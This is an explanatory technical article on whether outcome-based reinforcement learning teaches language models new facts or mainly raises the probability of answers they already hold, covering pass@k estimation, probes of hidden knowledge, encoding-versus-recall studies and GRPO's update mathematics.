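# Does outcome-based reinforcement learning teach language models new facts, or only bring out facts they already hold?

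## What would it mean for training to add a fact?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, the model picks one token, appends it to the passage and repeats the step. Models absorb many facts from the text they train on. A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can draw from its weights alone. Researchers test this knowledge with closed-book questions, which are factual questions that the model answers without access to documents or search.

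Developers usually train a model further after this first stage. In one method, outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and earns a reward only if the final answer is correct. The method is best known from mathematics and programming, but it also works on plain factual questions. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained open models this way and raised their closed-book accuracy by a relative average of about 27%. The test questions shared no facts with the training questions, which makes the gain a little strange. Either the training somehow wrote new facts into the weights, or the models could already produce the correct answers and the training made them do so more often.

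### One question, five answers

Suppose we ask a model in which town Ottilie Brandhorst, an invented botanist, was born. The correct answer is Lübeck, but the model gives Hamburg a probability of 50%, Bremen 20%, Kiel 15%, Lübeck 10% and Rostock 5%. A real model would spread some probability over thousands of other strings, and would give "Lübeck" and "She was born in Lübeck" separate probabilities. This example combines all wordings of an answer and ignores the other strings.

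To produce the greedy answer, the program running the model picks the most probable token at every step. Here that answer is always Hamburg. (When answers run to several tokens, this method can miss the most probable whole answer. Treating each town as one token avoids the problem.) To sample an answer, the program instead draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. About ten of a hundred sampled answers would be Lübeck.

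Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked a model the same question 100 times and counted how often its most common answer came up. The more often it came up, the more likely it was to be correct, and for OpenAI's o1-preview the frequency roughly equalled the probability of being correct. A test that uses only greedy answers ignores how often other answers appear, so it records the Brandhorst question as a failure, just as it would if Lübeck never appeared.

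### What the model sees and what comes back

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token at every position in an enormous body of text. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. If the text contains the sentence "Ottilie Brandhorst was born in Lübeck", the correct town is the target after "born in".

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as real documents sometimes do, Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by continuing next-token training on questions paired with correct answers, which the model learns to imitate. If the training data pairs the Brandhorst question with "Lübeck", the update raises the probability of that answer, however low it was before.

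In RL, the model isn't shown the correct answer. It sees the question and generates a rollout, which consists of an answer and any reasoning before it. A grader compares the model's answer with the correct one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The update then makes rewarded rollouts more probable and unrewarded ones less probable. Yang and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others sampled for the same question, and they sampled five rollouts per question. The model is trained on the word "Lübeck" only if one of its own rollouts contains it.

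Dwarkesh Patel's *bits per sample* illustrates the contrast with an untrained model completing "The sky is". Supervised training supplies the next word, "blue". RL would let the model guess "halcyon", mark that wrong, do the same with "serendipity", and continue through a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens. The Brandhorst case is much easier because the model starts with a one in ten chance of saying Lübeck, so five rollouts will include at least one Lübeck about 41% of the time. When they don't, all five receive a reward of 0. Because GRPO scores them only against one another, the reward then pushes the model neither away from Hamburg or Bremen nor towards Lübeck.

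RL of this kind is on-policy, meaning it trains on outputs sampled from the current model. SFT on answers that somebody else wrote is off-policy. In *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, Kevin Lu compares on-policy RL to playing chess without a coach. The player gets feedback on their own play, but only once per game, and the result doesn't show which move lost. Off-policy imitation is more like watching a grandmaster, whose games pass through positions a beginner will rarely reach. When a factual answer is one word long, the problem of locating the mistake largely disappears, but marking the answer wrong still doesn't reveal the correct one.

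### Two readings of the same gain

Suppose that after RL the model answers "Lübeck" 80% of the time. The training may have moved probability among answers the model could already produce (redistribution), or it may have stored a fact the model did not hold before (injection).

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, work out how RL redistributes probability in an ideal case that actual training only approximates. RL often includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The distribution that best balances reward against this penalty is the old distribution with each probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward, then rescaled to sum to one. With a right-or-wrong reward, all the wrong answers share one factor and the correct answer gets a larger one. If the correct answer's factor is 36 times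 as large, Lübeck's probability rises from 10% to 80%. The wrong answers keep their proportions to one another, so Hamburg stays two and a half times as probable as Bremen.

Injection has to start from a different point. The table compares the original model with one that gives Lübeck a probability of one in a billion. For the second model, the "after" column assumes that some form of training taught it the fact equally well. Figures are rounded.

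| Answer | Original model, before | After redistribution | Model lacking the fact, before | After injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 50% | 11% | 56% | 11% |
| Bremen | 20% | 4% | 22% | 4% |
| Kiel | 15% | 3% | 17% | 3% |
| Lübeck (correct) | 10% | 80% | 0.0000001% | 80% |
| Rostock | 5% | 1% | 6% | 1% |

In both models, the greedy answer changes from Hamburg to Lübeck, so an accuracy score would record the same improvement. Telling the two readings apart therefore takes evidence about the model before training, such as whether Lübeck appears among many sampled answers (a measure called pass@k), or whether the model can complete a sentence like the one it first learned the fact from. The readings also differ on questions that were not part of the training. Storing Brandhorst's birthplace does not help the model with anyone else's, whereas a general shift towards correct answers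 that it already holds but rarely gives could help with people who were not in the training data. Yang and colleagues argue that their gains are mostly this kind of redistribution.

Other kinds of training do inject new facts. Thinking Machines took Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and trained it to predict the text of internal company documents it had never seen. Its score on questions about those documents rose from 18% to 43%. According to the Thinking Machines essay, a model without the documents can only guess, so the initial 18% apparently came from guessing.

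So a model can give a correct answer some probability without holding the fact. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found that models could guess certain kinds of fact, such as nationalities, from surface clues in a person's name. Lübeck's 10% could come from the same kind of guess. A model whose training data never mentioned Ottilie Brandhorst might treat her name as north German and divide the probability among the region's larger ports.

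### How much probability counts as holding a fact?

Redistribution and injection are the ends of a range, because a model gives every possible answer some probability. Its last step, the softmax function, turns scores into probabilities that are always above zero. Every model can therefore "already produce" every answer in a formal sense, and on a strict definition nothing could count as injection.

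*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) runs into this difficulty. It defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems the model would solve at least once under unlimited resampling, and counts RL as expanding the boundary if the trained model solves a problem outside the starting model's set. This cleanly separates new abilities from greater reliability. But if the starting model never gives any answer a probability of exactly zero, its boundary already includes every closed-book question with a short answer, so RL cannot expand the boundary on those questions.

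A usable definition needs a threshold. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, note that many correct answers are so improbable that no realistic amount of sampling would reveal them. They propose counting a question as accessible only if the model's chance of answering it correctly exceeds some small positive number. At a probability of one in a billion, it would take roughly 700 million samples to have an even chance of seeing Lübeck once. Yang and colleagues' training made only 40 attempts at each question, in eight passes of five rollouts. At the starting probabilities, the original model would say Lübeck at least once in 40 attempts more than 98% of the time, while the model lacking the fact would have about a one in 25 million chance. Even if that model did get the reward, the 36-fold increase in odds that raised Lübeck from 10% to 80% would only raise it from one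 in a billion to 36 in a billion. Training that raises an answer from one in a billion to 80% has added something, because a definition of redistribution that included such a change would exclude almost nothing.

The cases in between are harder. Li and Liu define a model's accessible support as the set of outputs it can practically produce within a finite budget. Some answers lie in "basins", where ordinary sampling produces them reliably. Others lie in "tails", where they are rare on a single try but appear with enough samples. Others are behind "barriers", and reaching them takes a series of improbable steps. Lübeck at 10% is in the tail. If its probability were one in a thousand, it would be missing from 128 samples 88% of the time, but 5,000 samples would almost certainly include it. Whether the model "could already produce" the answer therefore depends on how many samples one is willing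 to draw. Li and Liu accept that their categories are relative to a particular model, sampling method and budget.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) sensibly concludes that the question of whether RL in general creates new capabilities is ill-posed in the abstract, and that a better question is what further training can do from a given starting state. For facts, this means that any claim about what training added should come with the probability the model gave the correct answer before training, or at least the number of samples in which that answer failed to appear.

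### The question sets

Most of the evidence comes from four public collections of questions. Natural Questions (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues) contains more than 300,000 real Google search queries, with answers that annotators marked on Wikipedia pages. TriviaQA (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) has about 95,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts, collected from 14 quiz websites. PopQA (Mallen and colleagues) has about 14,000 questions generated by template from the database Wikidata, many of them about little-known people and things. SimpleQA (Wei and colleagues) has 4,326 short questions, each meant to have a single indisputable answer. It includes only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models got wrong.

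Natural Questions and TriviaQA originally came with documents for the model to read, which closed-book experiments leave out. The sets differ greatly in difficulty. Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, another open model of about 8 billion parameters, before any RL. Its greedy answers were correct for 64% of their TriviaQA test questions, 30% of Natural Questions, 24% of PopQA and 5% of SimpleQA.

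### Why it matters for correcting errors

Some developers hope to make models more truthful by rewarding true statements. In the scheme that *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes, a second model checks each response against retrieved documents and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds one. The training also penalizes drift from the starting model, to preserve the probability that model gave to correct answers. The scheme therefore relies on the starting model already being able to produce correct answers. When the model lacks the knowledge, the desired response is "I do not know".

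How much such a reward can achieve depends on why models get facts wrong. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) tested several leading models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 could reproduce 95–98% of them when given text resembling the original context, yet failed to recall 26–34% when asked directly. According to Calderon and Yona, a model that never stored a fact needs to be larger or trained on broader data, while for one that stored the fact but cannot recall it, further training or extra reasoning may be enough.

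If RL mainly redistributes probability among answers a model can already produce, then rewarding correct answers is a promising way to improve recall but a poor way to add missing facts, because a model that lacks a fact can only get the answer right by a lucky guess. The high share of facts that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 already store would then be encouraging. But this is an extrapolation, because Yang and colleagues measured the effect of RL on factual answers in open models with at most 72 billion parameters.

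## How can one tell a fact the model holds from one it lacks?

A model that answers a question correctly one time in ten may hold the fact or may be guessing. To tell the cases apart, researchers sample many answers, prompt the model with the training text in which the fact probably appeared, or train a small classifier on the network's internal activations. Any of these tests can misclassify a guess as a stored fact or fail to detect a fact the model holds.

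### Sampling many answers

Repeated sampling yields pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This formula gives the earlier 41% chance of seeing Lübeck in five rollouts.

Researchers usually don't know p. With an open model, they can compute the probability of one particular string, but a correct answer can be worded in many ways, so they generally sample answers and count the correct ones. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that putting the observed share of correct answers into the formula in place of p gives a biased estimate. If we estimate pass@5 this way from five answers to the Brandhorst question, the estimate averages about 30% over many repetitions, while the true value is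 41%.

Their own estimator avoids the bias. They draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. Then they work out what share of all possible groups of k samples contains at least one correct answer:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of ten samples is "Lübeck", 126 of the 252 possible groups of five leave it out, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. A single estimate can be off, as this one is, but the errors average out to zero, and the published scores are averages over many questions.

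Pass@k also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, because higher temperatures produce more varied answers. So a paper's report that an answer never appeared holds only for the settings used.

It also holds only for the number of samples drawn. Yang and colleagues found that RL fixed 6–13% of the questions with no correct answer among 128 earlier samples, and they take this as a sign of deeply suppressed knowledge. But an answer with a probability of 2.3% will be missing from 128 samples 5% of the time, so 2.3% is the usual 95% upper bound for an answer that never appeared. An answer that the model gives once in 43 tries isn't very deeply suppressed, and another 256 samples would almost certainly include it. Most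 of the answers in such a group are probably much rarer than that, but we can't tell how much rarer from a count of zero. Even after 1,000 misses, the bound is 0.3%.

Guessing can cause the opposite error, which is to credit a model with a fact it lacks. Suppose a model must give the year of an event but knows only the 50-year period in which it fell. If it gives each of those years the same probability, pass@1 is 2%, but pass@256 is about 99%. Anyone who treated a high pass@256 as proof of knowledge would conclude that the model knows nearly every date of this kind.

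*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on mathematics problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 samples per problem, the model reached a pass@k of 1. The paper also shows that pass@k is a weighted average over success rates, and that large values of k put almost all the weight on rates near zero. At k = 256, more than 99% of the weight falls on rates below 2%.

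Their alternative, Cover@τ, is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. A threshold of 20% would exclude the guessed years, but it would also exclude Lübeck at 10%, even if the model had read the fact and recalled it unreliably. A model that guesses between two likely nationalities will be right about half the time, which is well above the threshold. No single cut-off suits every question, because the success rate of a guess depends on how many plausible answers there are.

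It helps to ask questions whose answers are hard to guess. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked only who a person's spouse is, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They left out birthplaces because a city, a region and a country can all be correct answers.

### Giving the original context back

Calderon and Yona separate stored facts from missing ones by giving the model the original context. They take their facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which most developers include in pretraining. One such fact is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

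A model counts as having encoded this fact if it names Paterson in response to either of two prompts. The first is the Wikipedia text up to just before Paterson's name, which the model has to continue. The second adds a question about the bassist to the same text, because a chat model may continue the text in some other sensible way. To count as knowing the fact, the model must correctly answer four questions without the Wikipedia text: two differently worded questions about who the bassist was, and two reverse questions about which band Paterson formed with the others.

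Another model grades eight sampled responses to each prompt. A prompt counts as passed if more than half of the gradable responses are correct. This threshold of 0.5 excludes most lucky guesses. With stricter thresholds, up to 0.99, the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts.

The researchers then repeat the four questions with thinking, which lets the model reason before it answers. Every fact gets one of five profiles:

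- encoding failure: the model neither encodes nor knows the fact
- recall failure: the model encodes the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking
- direct recall: the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking
- recall with thinking: the model encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking
- inference without encoding: the model doesn't encode the fact but gets it right with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts

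The table gives rounded results from Calderon and Yona for six of their 13 models, all run without thinking. It therefore combines recall failures with facts that the models recalled only with thinking. Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google, and sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled | Recalled, as a share of encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
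| Gemini 3 Pro | 2% | 26% | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 5% | 34% | 62% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | 40% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36% | 40% | 24% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57% | 33% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 86% | 14% | 1% | 6% |

Calderon and Yona conclude that making models larger improves storage more than recall, because larger models rarely fail to encode facts but still fail to recall some of them. The last column qualifies this slightly, since the larger Gemma models stored more facts and also recalled a larger share of what they had stored.

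The lower rows matter more for this question than the figures for Gemini and GPT-5, because the direct experiments on RL and factual recall use open models. If Llama-3.1-8B resembles the Gemma models closest to it in size, it encodes roughly half of these facts. RL could then still help it recall many facts, but it would lack many others.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two prompts, but knows it only if it passes all four of the others. A model that passed each of the six prompts 90% of the time, independently, would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, even if the original context gave it no help. This example exaggerates the effect, because real models tend to pass or fail prompts about the same fact together. A fairer comparison uses only the two forward questions. GPT-5 passed both for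 83% of the facts it encoded, so it could not reliably recall about one in six.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and Yona compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 85% of the popular ones but only 63% of the rare ones. So its trouble with rare facts was mostly in recalling them. The same was true of ten of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which more often had not stored the rare facts.

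The direction of the question matters too. GPT-5 passed the forward questions for 83% of its encoded facts and the reverse questions for 74%. Earlier researchers called this weakness the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't say what B is. When Calderon and Yona made the questions multiple-choice, the reverse versions were no harder than the forward ones, and for nine models they were easier. The models could pick out Love and Money from four bands even when they could not produce such a name unaided. This counts against one explanation of the curse, that the model stores the link in one direction only.

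This is decent evidence that the model has some link in both directions. It doesn't prove that the model stores the whole fact, since an association too weak to produce a name may still be enough to choose among four options. Rewording the questions, by contrast, made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests.

### Can the context give the answer away?

A model might correctly complete a passage about a Scottish band without having stored the fact, because the passage makes some names more likely than others. Calderon and Yona guard against this by selecting answers that are hard to guess from the preceding text and by not letting the model reason during the encoding test. A model might also hold a fact but fail to complete the passage, though this seems uncommon. Fewer than 0.5% of facts appeared not to be encoded even though the model knew them without thinking.

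The choice of Wikipedia is a bigger limitation. Developers are likely to favour it in pretraining, and the researchers looked for facts that even small models had a chance of storing. They also dropped any fact with a question that was ambiguous or had several answers, which removed more than half of their 5,000 candidates. The 95–98% encoding rate for the leading models therefore applies to clear, checkable facts from Wikipedia. We can infer little from it about a company's internal documents, a local newspaper report or events after training. Even the "rare" facts are rare only by Wikipedia's standards, since each subject has its own page.

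A more direct check is to look at the training data. This is impossible for most models, but the developers of OLMo 2, a family of open models, published the full text they trained on. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions from passages in that text, and others about events after the models' release. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly answered 80–83% of the questions drawn from the training text and about 44% of those about later events.

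The second figure shows how well a model can do by elimination and guesswork on facts it has probably never seen. It may be too low, because the researchers had removed every question that any of three OLMo 2 models could answer in open-ended form. The first figure is also limited, because finding a fact in the training text proves only that the model had a chance to learn it, not that it did.

### Reading the internal states

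Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is correct. If the probe identifies correct answers that the model rarely or never gives, the model may hold more facts than its output shows.

Gekhman and colleagues measured this in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, and another model marked each one right or wrong. If the correct answer from their dataset was not among the samples, they added it.

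They could then grade any method of scoring answers by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculating the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. The Brandhorst example has four pairs. By the model's output probabilities, Lübeck scores higher than Rostock but lower than Hamburg, Bremen and Kiel, so the grade is 0.25. A grade of 1 means that every correct answer scored higher than every incorrect one, which they treat as perfect knowledge of the fact.

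Some of the scoring methods were external, meaning they used only the model's output probabilities. These were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model would call the answer correct when asked to judge it. The internal method was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, using fixed weights. Under the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the internal method gets a clearly higher grade than every external one. All three models met this definition on all four types of question. The internal method's average advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

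One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. It gave the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability close to zero and never produced it in 1,000 samples, although some samples were "Volvo". When asked to judge the answers, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be correct, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

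For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues then also required the model to give the dataset's answer a probability below 1%, and 7.2% of the questions still qualified. If the probe is reliable, a model can hold a fact securely and still not produce it in 1,000 samples.

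### Did the probe learn the answers itself?

A probe is a trained model too, so its success might reflect what it learned in its own training. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave words arbitrary labels that a probe could only memorise. If a probe predicts these labels as well as it predicts real grammatical categories, its accuracy is little evidence of what the underlying network represents. They found that the gap between accuracy on real categories and accuracy on arbitrary labels was larger for linear probes than for more flexible probes that predicted the real categories about as well.

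*Inside-Out* uses a linear probe. Gekhman and colleagues removed the test questions from the probe's 2,000-question training set. For the questions about marriage, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question. So the probe can't have just memorised who wrote a particular book.

The probe might instead have learned some general sign of a correct answer, such as whether the question is easy for the model. Two features of the design count against this. The grade compares answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't affect it. And the researchers trained the probe on questions the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one from the same model. The probe therefore had to learn what separates right answers from wrong ones when the model probably holds the fact.

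However, the probe could have learned to prefer standard names. In its training set, the correct answers matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which makes odd phrasing more likely. In the cases where the model never produced the correct answer, that answer came from the dataset and the wrong ones came from the model, so this preference would make the model look more knowledgeable than it is. A simple check would be to add a wrong answer from the same dataset to each list.

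The worry is plausible. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write conclusions to logic problems, then used ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, to predict whether each conclusion was correct. These features did at least as well as probes on the models' hidden states.

They also question how hidden such knowledge is. One 0.6-billion-parameter model answered yes to all 1,200 conclusions they asked it to check, half of which were false. But its "yes" was more probable for the true conclusions than for the false ones, and moving the cut-off between yes and no raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. A probe added only a little to what these probabilities showed, and almost nothing in an 8-billion-parameter model.

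This second objection is weaker against *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues grade only the order of the answers, which doesn't change when a cut-off moves. Their probe also outperformed the model's own judgement of each answer, which was the best of the external methods. Villuri and colleagues, moreover, used artificial logic and maze problems, where the model has to compute the answer and doesn't need to recall anything.

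Other experiments suggest that probes do pick up something specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. At first, probes that read a different model's hidden states did about as well as probes that read the model's own. But the models succeeded and failed on the same questions about 80% of the time, so a probe could do well by spotting easy questions. On factual questions that only one of the two models got right, probes on the model's own states did better by about 5%, but they had no advantage on mathematics. The effect is modest, and the probes predict whether the model will be right, not which answer is correct.

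In experiments with OLMo 2, Ye and colleagues found that linear probes scored 71–83% on questions from the training text but 51–64% on questions about later events. If the probes had learned the answers themselves or relied on tidy wording, they should have scored about as well on both sets. However, Ye and colleagues kept only the later questions that the models got wrong, so this selection may explain part of the difference.

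Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present in the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, warns that a probe may find a property that plays no part in the model's own task. A failed probe proves even less, because it shows only that a linear classifier could not find the property where the researchers looked (*Excess Separability*, 2026).

Prompting with the original context could settle some of these doubts. Calderon and Yona suggest that the model may produce, in the right context, facts that only a probe seems to detect. Researchers could give Gemma the opening of an article about the Volvo B58 and see whether it names Volvo Buses. If it did, they would not need to rely on a trained classifier.

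## What can a right-or-wrong reward change?

Gemma never gave the correct answer to the Volvo question in 1,000 samples. If a developer had trained it by rewarding that answer, a run of ordinary length would probably have produced no rewards. The effect of a right-or-wrong reward depends heavily on how probable the correct answer already is, and for a single question we can calculate this relation exactly.

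### The push on the correct answer

Softmax turns each answer's score, called a logit, into a probability by raising the number e to the power of the score and dividing the result by the sum of these results for all answers. In the Brandhorst example, the possible answers are the five towns, and p is the probability of the correct one.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is simply p. RL follows the slope of this average, so it changes each logit in proportion to how much p would rise if that logit rose slightly. Differentiating the softmax gives the slopes:

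- for the correct answer: p(1 − p)
- for a wrong answer with probability q: −pq

The push on Lübeck is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Hamburg gets −0.05, Bremen −0.02, Kiel −0.015 and Rostock −0.005, and the five pushes sum to zero. In a real model, these pushes change weights that all questions share, so an update for one question can also change the answers to others.

GRPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it estimates the slopes by sampling. It draws an answer, finds the change that would make that answer more probable, and multiplies the change by the reward. If the model draws Lübeck with probability p, the change for that answer is a push of 1 − p on its logit, so the average push is p(1 − p). This average peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%. It shrinks toward zero at either extreme, because a model that almost always answers Lübeck has little left to gain and one that almost never does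 is rarely rewarded.

SFT instead maximizes the logarithm of p, so it pushes the correct answer by 1 − p and each wrong answer by −q. Each of these is the RL push divided by p. SFT therefore pushes Lübeck up by 0.9, ten times as hard as RL does. If Lübeck's probability started at one in a billion, SFT would push it up about a billion times as hard as RL.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, describe the same relation in reverse, treating SFT as RL with a reward of 1/p for the correct answer. They think this extra weight makes training unstable, so they remove it by multiplying the SFT loss by p. On mathematics, their version raised one small model's average score by 15.7 points, compared with 2.1 for ordinary SFT. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that the model samples the answer with probability p, which cancels the 1/p, so the push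 on the logit stays bounded. Multiplying the loss by p would probably make missing facts harder to learn, because it brings back the factor that makes RL so weak on improbable answers.

In the simplest form of RL, wrong answers have no effect on the update, so the model learns only from correct answers it has already given. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that such an update is the same as an SFT update on the model's own correct outputs, scaled by the share of outputs that were correct.

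### How much slower is RL on an improbable answer?

In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that when a model's answers to a question nearly all earn the same reward, the average RL update for that question is close to zero, however bad the answers are. In a simplified linear model, they also compared how long RL and SFT take to make the correct answer the most probable one. With a right-or-wrong reward and a small starting probability p of the correct answer, RL's time grows at least in proportion to 1/p, and SFT's at most in proportion to log(1/p). At these rates, lowering p from one in a thousand to one in a billion makes RL a million times slower and SFT three times slower.

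To rule out bad luck in sampling as the cause, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the average update exactly. They first trained each network to treat several labels as plausible for an example, then rewarded a label outside that set. RL still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while SFT quickly reached the maximum.

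A larger learning rate doesn't solve the problem, because it scales up the updates for all questions by the same factor, so those with improbable correct answers still improve more slowly than the rest. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about accompanying passages, RL alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. Raising the learning rate or temperature didn't help, but RL after SFT reached 0.54. Before SFT, the model often continued the passage instead of answering, so SFT may have taught it mainly how to respond. This result is therefore better evidence about low starting probabilities than about learning facts.

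### GRPO in formulas

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a cheaper alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of the group instead. If the rollouts for a question earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, rollout i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

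where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every token in the rollout more probable, and a negative one makes every token less probable. If one of five rollouts says Lübeck, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4. The Lübeck rollout gets an advantage of 2 and each of the others gets −0.5.

For each token, training then maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the rollout. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The last term is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its strength. If π is the token's current probability and π₀ its probability under the starting model, the drift estimate is

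D = π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1

which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. It estimates a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Yang and colleagues set the clipping limit ε to 0.2. Once a rewarded token has become 20% more probable than when the model sampled it, a further rise earns no credit until the model samples again. Lübeck, which starts at 10%, stops earning credit at 12%, and an answer that starts at 0.1% stops at 0.12%. An answer at 1% would need 22 successive rises of 20% to pass 50%. Clipping has an effect only when the trainer takes several steps on the same rollouts, and *DeepSeekMath* took only one.

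Some later recipes loosen these restraints. *AgentMath* (2025) follows an algorithm called DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) in dropping the KL penalty and raising the upper clipping limit so that improbable tokens can gain probability more easily. In some experiments described later, clipping kept models from learning new facts.

### When every rollout fails

When all five rollouts are wrong or all five are right, every advantage is zero, so only the KL penalty changes the model, pulling it back towards its starting point.

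Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the size of the update for every other case. If k of G rollouts are correct, the first update is

√(k(G − k)) / G

times the difference between two averages: the direction that favours the correct rollouts and the direction that favours the wrong ones. With five rollouts, the multiplier is 0.4 for one success and 0.49 for two. A single lucky answer therefore counts for about four-fifths of the maximum.

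Dividing by the standard deviation helps improbable answers. Some versions of GRPO skip this step, which lowers the multiplier for one success in five from 0.4 to 0.16. In very large groups, the division changes the average push from p(1 − p) to its square root, which is ten times as large for an answer with a probability of 1%. In groups of five, the push is only about 2.5 times as large, because most groups still contain no success. For very improbable answers, the average push still shrinks in proportion to p.

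Groups with identical rewards are common in practice. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, about 44% of the problems would give no update on a given pass. They count 11% of the problems as unable to give an update at any group size, because the model solved them either every time or never. That is too strict, because a problem with no success in 64 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 4.6%, by the same 95% bound as before.

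DAPO discards groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect and samples more. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) writes this into its objective by requiring every group to contain at least one correct and one incorrect answer. This avoids wasted updates but can't produce a correct answer that the model doesn't sample.

Another option is to compare rewards with a fixed number instead of the group's average, so that training still makes the answers in an all-wrong group less likely. That would lower the probability of Hamburg and Bremen, but the probability they lost would go to every other answer, right or wrong. Elimination would eventually leave Lübeck if there were only five candidate towns, but with thousands it would mostly replace one wrong answer with another.

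### Forty attempts

The table assumes 40 attempts per question, the number Yang and colleagues used, and that each answer's probability stays fixed throughout. The push columns use the simple formulas above, without GRPO's division.

| Starting probability | SFT push | Average RL push | At least one success in 5 | At least one success in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 41% | 98.5% |
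| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 4.9% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| One in a billion | almost 1 | 0.000000001 | 0.0000005% | 0.000004% |

If a model misses a question in all 128 test samples, its chance of answering correctly could still plausibly be as high as 2.3% per attempt. At that rate, it would have a 61% chance of getting the answer at least once in 40 attempts. So a model can miss a question in every test sample before training and still earn a reward for it during training.

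An answer's probability doesn't stay fixed during training. One success makes the next more likely, and updates from other questions can also raise or lower it. The last column is therefore a rough guide to whether a question's own reward can begin to have an effect, and it gives little information about the effects of the rest of the training set.

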